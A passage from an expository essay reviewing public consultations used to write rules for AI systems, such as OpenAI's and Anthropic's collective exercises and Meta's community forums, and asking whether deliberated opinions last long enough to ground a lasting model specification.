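Teng and colleagues' argument that the persuasion lasted two weeks is less convincing. Between the second rating and the follow-up, the high ratings in the neutral rounds fell significantly, which they attribute to regression to the mean, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. They take this contrast as evidence of a lasting effect. But a fall in the control ratings alone would narrow the gap between the two groups of ratings, and could even close it. To rule this out, they would need to compare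 the total change from the first rating to the follow-up for acts that started at the same level. The supplement compares only the first rating with the second, and the second with the follow-up.

The cause of the immediate effect is also in some doubt. People who discussed the manager's behaviour for five minutes had a reason to reconsider their rating, and might have moved towards the middle even if the chatbot had presented both sides fairly. Those who spent the five minutes on cats and dogs could repeat the rating they remembered. A balanced conversation about the same act would have separated persuasion from reflection, but the experiment did not include one.

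Despite the paper's title, the result concerns judgements of particular acts rather than basic values. The researchers chose acts that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, so that judgements could move in either direction. Overall, the conversations had no clear lasting effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers, but this may be because the chatbot's instructions concerned only how immoral the acts were.

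A better version of the experiment would choose the chatbot's side at random, regardless of each person's first rating, so that half of the people who started at 8 heard arguments for an even stricter view. Regression to the mean would then affect both halves equally, and any difference between them two weeks later would be due to what the chatbot argued.

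## Deliberation sessions held to set rules for AI systems

Since 2022, technology companies and researchers have asked thousands of people how AI systems and online platforms should behave. Some answers have led to changes in a value specification. No account of the main exercises reports asking the same people the same questions again weeks or months later, so the share of opinion change that lasted cannot be calculated for any of them. The exercises also involved very different amounts of discussion, which affects how much opinion change there was to fade.

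### Three rounds on medical advice

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise that closely matches the invented consultation on medical advice. With a grant from OpenAI, the team developed policies on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. Each policy took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000. For each one, the team recruited 250 to 300 Americans to suggest ideas, another 250 to 300 to criticise a draft, and a further 1,000 to vote on the final version.

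Participants read background information, typed answers to open questions and voted on other people's answers, but never spoke to each other directly. The team then looked for answers with high "bridging agreement", which is the lowest level of support in any demographic group. An answer that 80% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans support scores 50%, so it ranks below one that 60% of each party supports. GPT-4 turned the best answers into draft clauses, the team selected 7 to 15 of them, and experts suggested improvements. Doctors, for instance, proposed telling the assistant which kinds of medical evidence to trust most.

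The final policy on medical advice had 75% support overall and at least 70% in every demographic group. Its least popular clause, with 63% support, was that assistants should share scientific information but not offer a diagnosis or treatment advice. None of the clauses mentions the user's age, so a developer would still have to decide how assistants should respond to teenagers.

Konya and colleagues asked some questions twice, but only within a single session. More people supported a policy after rating its clauses one by one than before. The team regards this as basic evidence that deliberation changed people's views. But there was no control group, so people may just have become more agreeable after approving a dozen sensible-sounding rules.

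Bringing in 1,000 new people for the final vote was a useful precaution, because they could have rejected the result if a few memorable answers had swayed the first group. But the newcomers also voted at the end of a session, after reading arguments for and against the policy, so their support could fade too.

Participants apparently didn't expect their rules to be permanent. The first clause of the medical policy, which had 74% support, is that the policy should be updated regularly as new issues arise and AI systems improve. Similar clauses in the policies on vaccines and wars had 88% and 92% support.

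### Voting and ranking without discussion

Anthropic calls its statement of Claude's values a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to help write an alternative one. On a platform called Polis, participants voted to agree, disagree or pass on short statements such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible". After casting 30 votes, they could add their own statements. Participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the team removed duplicates and unusable entries.

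The team used the votes to divide participants into two groups with different opinions, then scored each statement by multiplying its support in the two groups:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

To enter the public constitution, a statement needed a score of about 0.723, the score it would get if 85% of each group agreed with it (0.85 × 0.85). The team chose this threshold so that the constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's existing one. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped, but the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on people with disabilities. A model trained on the public version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did about as well on language and mathematics.

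For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged AI replies rather than principles. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time.

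OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, adopting some and rejecting or postponing others. Its reviewers also considered risks that participants had no reason to think about when judging single replies, such as large-scale political persuasion. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the proposals with participants and that its methods don't capture how principles shift over time. In a later exercise with the same prompts, OpenAI had people rate criteria for a reply from −10 to 10.

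Participants in these exercises did not discuss anything with each other, so there was probably little immediate effect to fade. The greater worry is that the same person might answer differently at another time. In the experiments on kidney allocation, people rarely changed their answers when nearly everyone agreed, which suggests that principles with 85% support in both groups are fairly stable. The rankings are more doubtful. OpenAI deliberately chose prompts where people could reasonably disagree about the best reply, so some participants would probably have ranked the replies differently a week later.

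### Interviews and an AI mediator

Stable principles can be too vague to be useful. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, cite "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", from the public constitution, as an example. Their project, which OpenAI also supported, aimed to collect values specific enough to guide a particular conversation.

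Five hundred Americans took part, for a median of 15 minutes. Each chose one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot, including one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to when answering the question, and summarised the result as a value. It then wrote stories about an imaginary person who moves from one participant's value to another's, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second.

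The result was a "moral graph" with 85 values and 100 arrows. The team ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that gives a value more weight if arrows lead to it from highly ranked values. A value can therefore come first even if few people suggested it.

Klingefjord and colleagues object to averaging people's values because values change as people learn, and they want the graph to record the direction of that learning. But GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and participants did not read a case for the opposite change, so the process was closer to persuasion than to deliberation. The team acknowledges that a convincing story might sway people and that nobody yet knows how much.

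Participants did see the outcome. Each saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought theirs had ended up in a fair position. It is unclear how much later this happened, but it does not measure persistence in any case, because participants were not asked to state their values again.

The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, helps small groups find a statement they can all support. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Participants write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafts many possible group statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, and returns the most promising ones for a vote. Participants then criticise the winner, and the system revises it. Each question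 takes about 15 minutes.

Groups in the study by Tessler and colleagues were less divided after deliberating than before. The questions concerned public policy, but a developer could use the same method to draft a rule for an AI system. Tessler and colleagues mention no later survey in their summary of the results, so the groups may have become more divided again after approving a common statement.

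### Who answered again

Meta's community forums, run with Stanford University, were online deliberative polls in which each participant joined up to four small-group discussions. The 2022 forum was about bullying and harassment in virtual spaces, and the 2023 forum was about generative AI. According to *Beyond Polarization*, participants took the second survey after the final session with experts.

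| Exercise | Participants | What they did | Result | Later survey of the same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konya and colleagues | 1,500–1,600 Americans per topic | One of three text dialogues held over about two weeks | Policies on medical advice, vaccines and wars | None reported |
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 Americans | Voted on at least 30 statements | A public constitution and an experimental model | None reported |
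| Klingefjord and colleagues | 500 Americans | Interview and stories, median 15 minutes | A graph of 85 values | Only about whether their value's position was fair, at an unstated time |
| Habermas Machine | Small groups | About 15 minutes per question | Group statements on public policy | None mentioned |
| Meta forum, 2022 | 6,342 people in 32 countries | Up to four group discussions | Opinions on 71 questions | None reported |
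| Meta forum, 2023 | 1,529 people in 4 countries | Up to four group discussions | Opinions on 44 questions | None reported |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked replies to 5–20 prompts | Changes to the Model Spec | None reported |

OpenAI had reason to think the answers might change. It gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways to consult the public, including the teams behind the policies and the moral graph. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's collective alignment team aims to make AI more democratic*, one of the programme's main lessons was that public opinion changes frequently, which affects how often a developer needs to collect it. This lesson is about the public as a whole, whose opinion can change even if no participant forgets a discussion.

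### Reordered opinions at Meta's forums

The forums at least had large control groups, with 6,101 people in 2022 and 1,094 in 2023. These people answered both surveys but received no briefing and joined no discussions.

To measure how far people changed places when ranked by opinion, the researchers behind *Beyond Polarization* used Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every possible pair of people:

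τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) ÷ all pairs

In the earlier example, four people went from 20, 40, 60 and 80 to 55, 30, 75 and 50. Three of the six pairs keep their order and three reverse, so τ is 0. If everyone moves up by ten points or halfway towards the average, no pair reverses and τ is 1. The percentages in the table are the share of pairs that reversed, which is (1 − τ) ÷ 2.

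| | Median τ, participants | Median τ, control group | Pairs reversed, participants | Pairs reversed, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 forum | 0.248 | 0.296 | 38% | 35% |
| 2023 forum | 0.327 | 0.385 | 34% | 31% |

About a third of the pairs of people in the control groups changed places, though none of them had attended a session. Many people give similar answers on a scale from 0 to 10, so someone who says 6 one time and 5 the next can change places with hundreds of others. Some people in the control groups may also have thought about the questions after the first survey, or reacted to the news.

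The forums reversed only two or three more pairs in every hundred, but the difference was very consistent. τ was lower among participants on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023. Looking only at the participants would have made the discussions appear to cause more than ten times as much reordering as they did.

Participants with extreme opinions moved towards the middle after the forums, but those with extreme opinions in the control groups did so almost as much. The researchers measured this by correlating people's first answers with how far they later moved in the opposite direction. In 2022, the correlation was 0.591 among participants and 0.582 in the control group. It would be about 0.71 if everyone answered at random both times.

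The forums differed most from the control groups in how much people disagreed. In 2022, participants' opinions became more spread out on 39% of the questions, compared with 3% in the control group.

The extra reordering could come from people reconsidering their positions or from conformity within the separate small groups where they talked. For example, one person might start at 4 out of 10, join a group of supporters and end at 7, while another starts at 6, joins a group of sceptics and ends at 3. Their order would reverse even though each had only followed their own group. Calculating τ separately within each group would help distinguish the two explanations.

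The team's analysis of a third event, in which 617 people from American colleges discussed political and economic reforms, fits both explanations. An AI model rated each comment as opposed, neutral or supportive. When a group's average comment was one step more supportive, its members' opinions moved about 1.6 points further towards support on the 11-point scale. Even people who said nothing on the topic moved 1.2 points further. The link was stronger when speakers backed up their comments with examples or anecdotes, as it should be if people respond to reasons. New ideas made no detectable difference. Nobody randomised what people said, so some groups may have made supportive comments because the briefing had already persuaded them.

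The measure also leaves out people who had no opinion in one of the surveys. In 2022, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among participants and from 9.4% to 7.6% in the control group. The forum therefore seems to have led some people to form an opinion for the first time, and those opinions could be among the easiest to lose.

### Preparing with a chatbot

An experiment shows that much of the opinion change in a session can happen before the discussion starts. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. The whole session took about half an hour.

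All participants read a short briefing and stated an opinion on a policy. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. It had instructions to stay neutral. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then stated their opinion again, discussed the policy by text, and stated their opinion a third time.

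During preparation, 30% of participants in the chatbot group changed their answer on the seven-point scale, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of those who watched the video. The video was unrelated to the policy, so the 17% indicates how often answers changed within minutes without a policy-related task, though some people may still have been thinking about the briefing.

The difference disappeared after the discussion. From start to finish, opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points in the chatbot group, 0.76 in the writing group and 0.79 in the video group, and the differences between these averages were not statistically significant. The chatbot made some of the change happen earlier but did not increase the total.

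Some people in the chatbot group also changed their minds while preparing and then moved at least partway back during the discussion. Opinions in this group moved by an average of 0.42 points during preparation and 0.55 during the discussion. The total would have been 0.97 points if everyone had kept moving in the same direction, but it was 0.73.

The chatbot did improve the discussions: an AI model that read the transcripts rated them 0.31 standard deviations higher in quality than those of the video groups. Most of the benefit was in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Under the elaboration likelihood model, opinions people work out for themselves should last longer, so the chatbot might matter more after six months than it did on the day. Li and colleagues did not test this, because their last survey came straight after the discussion.

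### How long a specification lasts

A rule that the public helps write may not stay in force for long. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024 and a revised version in February 2025. Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec* links to another version from 27 October 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update on 18 August 2026. OpenAI has therefore revised the document at least three times in little more than two years.

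OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes the Spec for the present or up to three months ahead. Common reasons for revising the Spec are public feedback, problems found inside the company, changes in its other policies, and new products or abilities. The last three do not depend on whether the public has changed its mind. The August 2026 update, for example, removed guidance meant for older models and clarified how the assistant should behave in personal interactions with teenagers. The announcement does not mention a public consultation.

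A clause can nevertheless last much longer than the version that introduced it. If OpenAI adopts a proposal from 1,000 people and keeps it through the next five revisions, it will still be following what those people thought on one occasion. Frequent revision gives the company chances to ask them again, but it does not report doing so in its account of the process.

The public has had some influence on OpenAI's Model Spec, though it is hard to say how much. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which accompanied the second version, OpenAI described pilot studies with about 1,000 people and said it wanted to consider much broader public input in future. The 2025 exercise led to changes in the Spec. OpenAI also says many revisions since the first release came from public feedback, but this includes feedback forms and published criticism as well as organised exercises.

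The Spec contains hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, and defaults, which they can. OpenAI says that the more authority a rule has, the less likely the company is to adopt a public proposal about it. OpenAI describes its safeguards for under-18s alongside the hard rules, so a vote on medical advice for teenagers would probably have less influence than one on the assistant's tone.

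It is less clear how much the public shaped Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues trained an experimental model on the public constitution and compared it with a model trained on the constitution that Anthropic had already published and was using for Claude. The comparison shows that Anthropic could have adopted the public's principles without making the model less capable, but not whether any of them are in the constitution Claude follows now.

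## Whether an opinion that fades can ground a lasting specification

Suppose a company will adopt a rule for its AI system only if at least 60% of participants support it. The proposed rule is that the system should refuse to give medical advice to minors, and support for it is 50% before a session, 65% at the end and 58% six months later. The company would adopt the rule if it counted votes at the end of the session, but reject it if it waited six months. These percentages are realistic, since they match the support for restoring voting rights to people with felony convictions at the American online event on democratic reform.

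If opinion in a control group stayed at 50%, the retained share is 53% (8 ÷ 15), which is more than most studies have found after so long. The decision still changes, because the threshold lies between the two later figures. Fading matters most for rules that only just pass. A rule whose support went from 50% to 80% and then to 66% would have lost the same share of its gain but passed on both dates.

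Combining the two results doesn't settle whether the rule passes. It passes if the company averages 65% and 58%, which gives 61.5%, but fails if the company requires 60% on both dates. With 300 randomly chosen participants, each figure also has a margin of error of between five and six points, so support in the wider population could have been above or below 60% on either date. The company can't stay neutral by leaving the rule out either, because the system will then answer the teenager.

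The company has at least four options. It could treat the vote on the day as authoritative, require opinions to prove stable, record participants' reasons or values instead of their verdicts, or keep asking participants for their opinions.

### The authority of the vote on the day

Fishkin and colleagues argue in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects* that a later return to old opinions "does not undermine the core purpose" of a consultation. After the event, memories fade, and the news may give people a one-sided account of the same issues. On this view, people answering six months later have lost touch with the arguments rather than judged them again more calmly. Similarly, courts don't ask jurors a year later whether they would still convict, and if a juror has forgotten the evidence by then, that is no reason to doubt the verdict.

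But a jury decides once, about a past event, whereas a specification applies every day, mostly to people who never attended the session. Even the participants may disagree with it for much of that time. Fishkin and colleagues call the result of a consultation a recommendation, which leaves someone else to decide whether to act on it and for how long. They also concede that reversion is a problem for anyone hoping to create a more deliberative society. A developer who wants the public to recognise the rules as its own has much the same problem.

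The argument also assumes that participants changed their minds because of what they learned. If some of them voted for the rule to please the moderator, the 65% overstated real support on the day, before any memories had faded.

### Stability as a condition

The philosopher John Rawls once set a stricter standard. Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, wanted to find principles of justice by starting from the considered judgements of competent people. To count, a judgement had to meet seven conditions:

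- The person faces no foreseeable consequences for making it.
- The person has nothing to gain from it.
- It concerns a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one.
- It follows a careful inquiry into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
- The person feels certain of it.
- It is stable.
- The person reaches it without consciously applying an ethical principle.

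A well-run session can meet several of these conditions, but a vote that reverses within six months fails the stability condition. Rawls gives the example of judges who decide similar cases differently from one day to the next. He thought it unreasonable to trust a judgement when competent people disagree about it, and a person who disagrees with their own earlier verdict raises a similar doubt.

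The condition excludes too much. Rawls required judgments to agree across people as well as over time, so a vote of 65% to 35% would probably fail even if nobody ever changed their mind. He could be this strict because he wanted clear cases from which to work out principles, whereas developers mostly need help with close calls. He also excluded hypothetical cases, which make up many of the questions that developers put to the public.

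Rawls expected a competent judge to be willing to reconsider an opinion in the light of new evidence and reasons, which is hard to combine with a strict demand for stability. Revision plays a larger part in his later method, reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* lists his later conditions for a considered judgement as the ability, opportunity and desire to judge correctly, together with confidence. These conditions do not include stability over time, and even firm convictions are only "provisional fixed points". An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that the equilibrium need not be stable, because people may modify it as they think of new considerations.

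Critics object that people can't rely on reflective equilibrium to decide what to believe if it lets the same person reach different conclusions at different times. Rawls accepted that there might be no unique equilibrium. It seems more sensible for a developer to treat stability as one piece of evidence about a judgement than to exclude judgements that aren't stable.

### Opinions that last for bad reasons

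Stability has limits even as evidence, because people can hold on to an opinion they have never weighed. In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) studied 547 people's opinions about government health care. In most earlier experiments, participants saw only the messages researchers gave them, and the effect of the first message faded. When participants in this study could choose what else to read, they stuck with the first framing they saw and rejected the later one. The effect was about as strong as when the researchers repeated the first message several times.

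A participant who supports the rule at the end of a session and then reads only articles about chatbots harming children could pass any test of stability in the same way.

Mistakes can last too. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, people read invented news stories containing a claim that the researchers later retracted. The claim still influenced their conclusions after the retraction, though less so when they were explicitly reminded of the claim.

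Some researchers have produced new opinions by trickery. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) surveyed Swedish voters on political questions during an election campaign, secretly altered some of their answers, and asked them to explain the new answers. The voters noticed no more than 22% of the alterations. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* that when people falsely believe they gave an answer and invent reasons for it, their attitudes can change lastingly. The participants gave these reasons only after the researchers had chosen the opinion for them.

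### Recording reasons or values

If verdicts are unreliable, a specification could record the reasons behind them. For example, it could require the system to protect young people from errors they can't detect, rather than to refuse medical questions from minors. Rawls's 1951 paper offers some theoretical support. He defines a considered judgement as one that states a preference without giving reasons. Principles, in his account, are an attempt to express what is "invariant" in many such judgements by different people at different times, so individual quirks tend to cancel out.

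People can also use a principle to correct a verdict. Rawls observed that people often blame others for traits they could not have changed. They frequently withdraw the blame when someone points out that it conflicts with a principle they accept.

There is fairly good evidence that people's values last longer than their verdicts on particular cases. People in the Dutch panel largely kept their basic values over 12 years, while many of the British participants reversed their verdicts on moral dilemmas within a week. In the sleeper-effect experiments, people's memory of a message faded more than their agreement with it, so a participant may well remember the conclusion but forget the argument for it.

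In a more direct comparison, Keswani and colleagues divided their 404 participants at the midpoint on two measures. The first was how consistently people chose between the same kidney patients. The second was how well statistical models of their choices in successive sessions agreed, which indicates whether they kept giving the same weight to things like waiting time and the number of dependent children. Of the 208 people with less consistent answers, only 55 were in the steadier half on the second measure, compared with about 104 if the two measures were unrelated. People whose choices wavered therefore usually seemed to waver in their priorities as well.

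This is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that people whose verdicts change generally have steady priorities. Keswani and colleagues estimated priorities from people's choices, so someone who clicked carelessly would look unsteady in both their verdicts and their priorities.

A bigger problem with recording only values is that someone still has to apply them. If the specification mentions only safety, the developer decides whether refusing to answer makes a frightened teenager safer, a question the participants may have thought they had settled. People may also be less able to supply general principles than judgements about specific cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers who want to draw on public opinion would use those judgements but not people's theories, because many people have no general moral principles or hold conflicting ones.

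A developer could record each rule with the reason for it. An entry might read, "Refuse to give minors drug doses, because the system gets one dose in 50 wrong and a teenager can't tell which." If the error rate later falls to one in 10,000, readers can see that the main reason for the rule no longer holds. They couldn't learn that from the percentage of people who voted for the rule.

### Asking again

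The remaining position is that no single measurement is enough, so developers should consult people repeatedly and revise the specification as they go. Keswani and colleagues cite work that favours updating an AI system's objectives over time when developers have only an incomplete account of what people want. Repeated consultation lets developers take new evidence into account without having to decide which date is the right one to measure opinion. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since developers already revise their specifications often and Konya and colleagues spent only about $10,000 on each policy.

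The weakness is that chance can repeatedly reverse a close decision. Suppose 61% of the population supports a rule, and the company asks a new random sample of 400 people every year. Support in about a third of the samples will fall below the 60% threshold, so two successive consultations will give opposite decisions more than 40% of the time, even though nobody has changed their mind.

The company could prevent most of these reversals by adopting a rule at 60% support and repealing it only if support falls below 50%. But then the order of the results matters, because a rule that gets 65% and later 58% stays in force, while one that starts at 58% is not adopted. A company could also schedule its consultations for moments when it expects the answers it wants, such as just after a competitor's scandal, so it would help to fix the dates in advance.

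If the company surveys new people at the end of a new session each time, any politeness or group pressure will affect every round. The results may then agree year after year even if most participants change their minds after they go home.

### What each cause of fading implies

Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, neither, or perhaps an average. They answer that it depends on why the preference changed. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients. If they did so because they were tired, a developer should ignore the change. If they were working out what mattered to them, their later choices are the better guide.

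The philosopher T. M. Scanlon makes a similar suggestion about disagreements between people. When two people have reflected conscientiously and reached different conclusions, he recommends finding the step where they diverged and asking who made the better decision there. The same approach works for comparing one person's opinions at two different times. The table applies it to five reasons why support for a rule might fade.

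| Why support faded | What this implies about the vote on the day | Which answer to follow |
|---|---|---|
| People forgot their reasons | It may still be sound | The earlier one |
| They went back to one-sided sources | It may still be sound, if the session was balanced | Usually the earlier one |
| They had wanted to please the organisers | Part of the change was never real | The later one, with caution |
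| They learned something new | It was reasonable then but is out of date | The later one |
| They answered at random | An individual vote means little, though the total may be informative | Neither on its own |

Someone who can't remember an argument after a month may never have thought it very important. But forgetting an argument doesn't show that it was wrong, and people often act sensibly on conclusions after they have forgotten the reasons for them.

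The explanation about one-sided sources needs care because it suits the organisers, who wrote the briefing and may be inclined to regard whatever people hear afterwards as biased. Some of what people hear may be an objection that the briefing left out, and that case belongs in the row about learning something new.

Random answering could produce the entire fall in the example. Suppose hardly anyone misreported their view on the day of the deliberation, and 65% still favour the rule six months later. If 23% of people on each side then report the opposite of their settled view, reported support would be 58% (0.23 + 0.54 × 0.65). The company would then reject a rule that nearly two thirds of participants still wanted.

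Several causes probably operate at once, and an average can't show how much each contributes. A method that gives extra weight to recent choices suits people who are learning, and one that tolerates errors suits people who are careless. Keswani and colleagues call for data on people's reasons as well as their choices, to tell the two groups apart.

### Whether people notice that they changed their minds

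People may not know whether they changed their minds, or why, so asking them may not be a reliable way to get such data. Himmelroos and Christensen (2024), in *Awareness of opinion change*, examined two deliberative events in Finland, a one-day event on nuclear power in 2006 with 135 people and a two-day event on immigration in 2012 with 207. Participants answered the same policy questions before and after, and also said whether their position had changed.

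Only 22% of participants at the first event and 21% at the second said that their opinions had changed. Those who said their opinions had not changed had switched sides on an average of 1.8 of the eight questions about nuclear power, or 1.9 of the 14 about immigration. Those who said their opinions had changed had switched on 2.8 and 3.1, respectively. So people had only a rough sense of when they had switched sides. People whose answers had become more extreme were particularly likely to say that nothing had changed.

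Himmelroos and Christensen conclude that asking people whether their opinions changed is a poor substitute for measuring those opinions repeatedly. They also think the results pose a problem for theories of deliberation, which generally assume that people change their minds knowingly, because they accept a better argument.

That second conclusion may be too strong. The analysis did not subtract the switching that happens without deliberation, and when a switch comes from a careless answer, there is no change of mind for the person to notice. Someone who goes from "somewhat against" to "strongly against" could also reasonably say their position is the same. Even so, an organiser who asks "Did today change your mind?" shouldn't trust the replies much.

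### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could learn more by reminding some participants of the arguments at the follow-up. At the end of a session on the medical-advice rule, every participant would vote, then write down their main reasons and the best argument on the other side. Six months later, a random half would reread their notes before voting again, and the rest would vote without a reminder. A control group that never attended would answer the same surveys.

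In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments on "inoculation", which means warning people about misleading claims before they see them. Across five experiments with 11,759 people, how much participants remembered was the best predictor of how long the effect lasted. In the first experiment, a message about the scientific consensus on climate change had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. For people who reread the message after about eight days, the effect at 29 days was 0.48.

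The second reading improved memory by 0.74 standard deviations compared with a single reading, but it strengthened the effect on beliefs by only 0.19, which could have been due to chance. Restoring a memory may therefore not restore much of an opinion. Maertens and colleagues also repeated the whole message, so fresh persuasion could explain part of any gain. Having participants reread their own notes, with an argument from each side, would reduce that problem.

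The reminder would test only for forgetting, so the experiment needs additions. A random half of participants could give their first opinion after the session in an apparently unrelated survey, as in the Florida canvassing study, instead of in the organisers' questionnaire. Everyone could answer the follow-up twice, a week apart. Another group could read a balanced summary that included replies to arguments common in the news since the session. The researchers could also hold a session with new people and a briefing updated with any evidence published since the first one.

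| Main cause of the fall from 65% to 58% | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Forgotten reasons | Support returns to about 65% among people who read their own notes |
| One-sided sources | The notes help little, but the balanced summary restores support |
| Wish to please | Support straight after the session is already about 58% in the unrelated survey |
| New evidence | The new session also ends at about 58% |
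| Random answering | Many people switch again within the week |

A reminder could also work for the wrong reason, because people may repeat an old vote just to be consistent. *Self-delivered misinformation* suggests how readily people accept a record of what they supposedly said. When participants did not notice that researchers had altered an answer, they later misremembered it in the direction of the alteration 68% of the time. For unaltered answers, they reported something different from their original answer 19% of the time. An experiment could test whether consistency explains a reminder's effect by having some participants read notes by another person who had voted the same way. If people's own notes had a much larger effect than equally good notes by someone else, consistency would be a likely explanation.

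The experiment would have to be large. If the notes brought support all the way back from 58% to 65%, the researchers would need follow-up answers from about 750 people in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the notes restored only half of the loss, they would need about 3,100 in each. The session itself would need more people, since some would not answer the follow-up. Meta's 2022 forum had 6,342 participants, enough to test for a full recovery even if half of them had dropped out.
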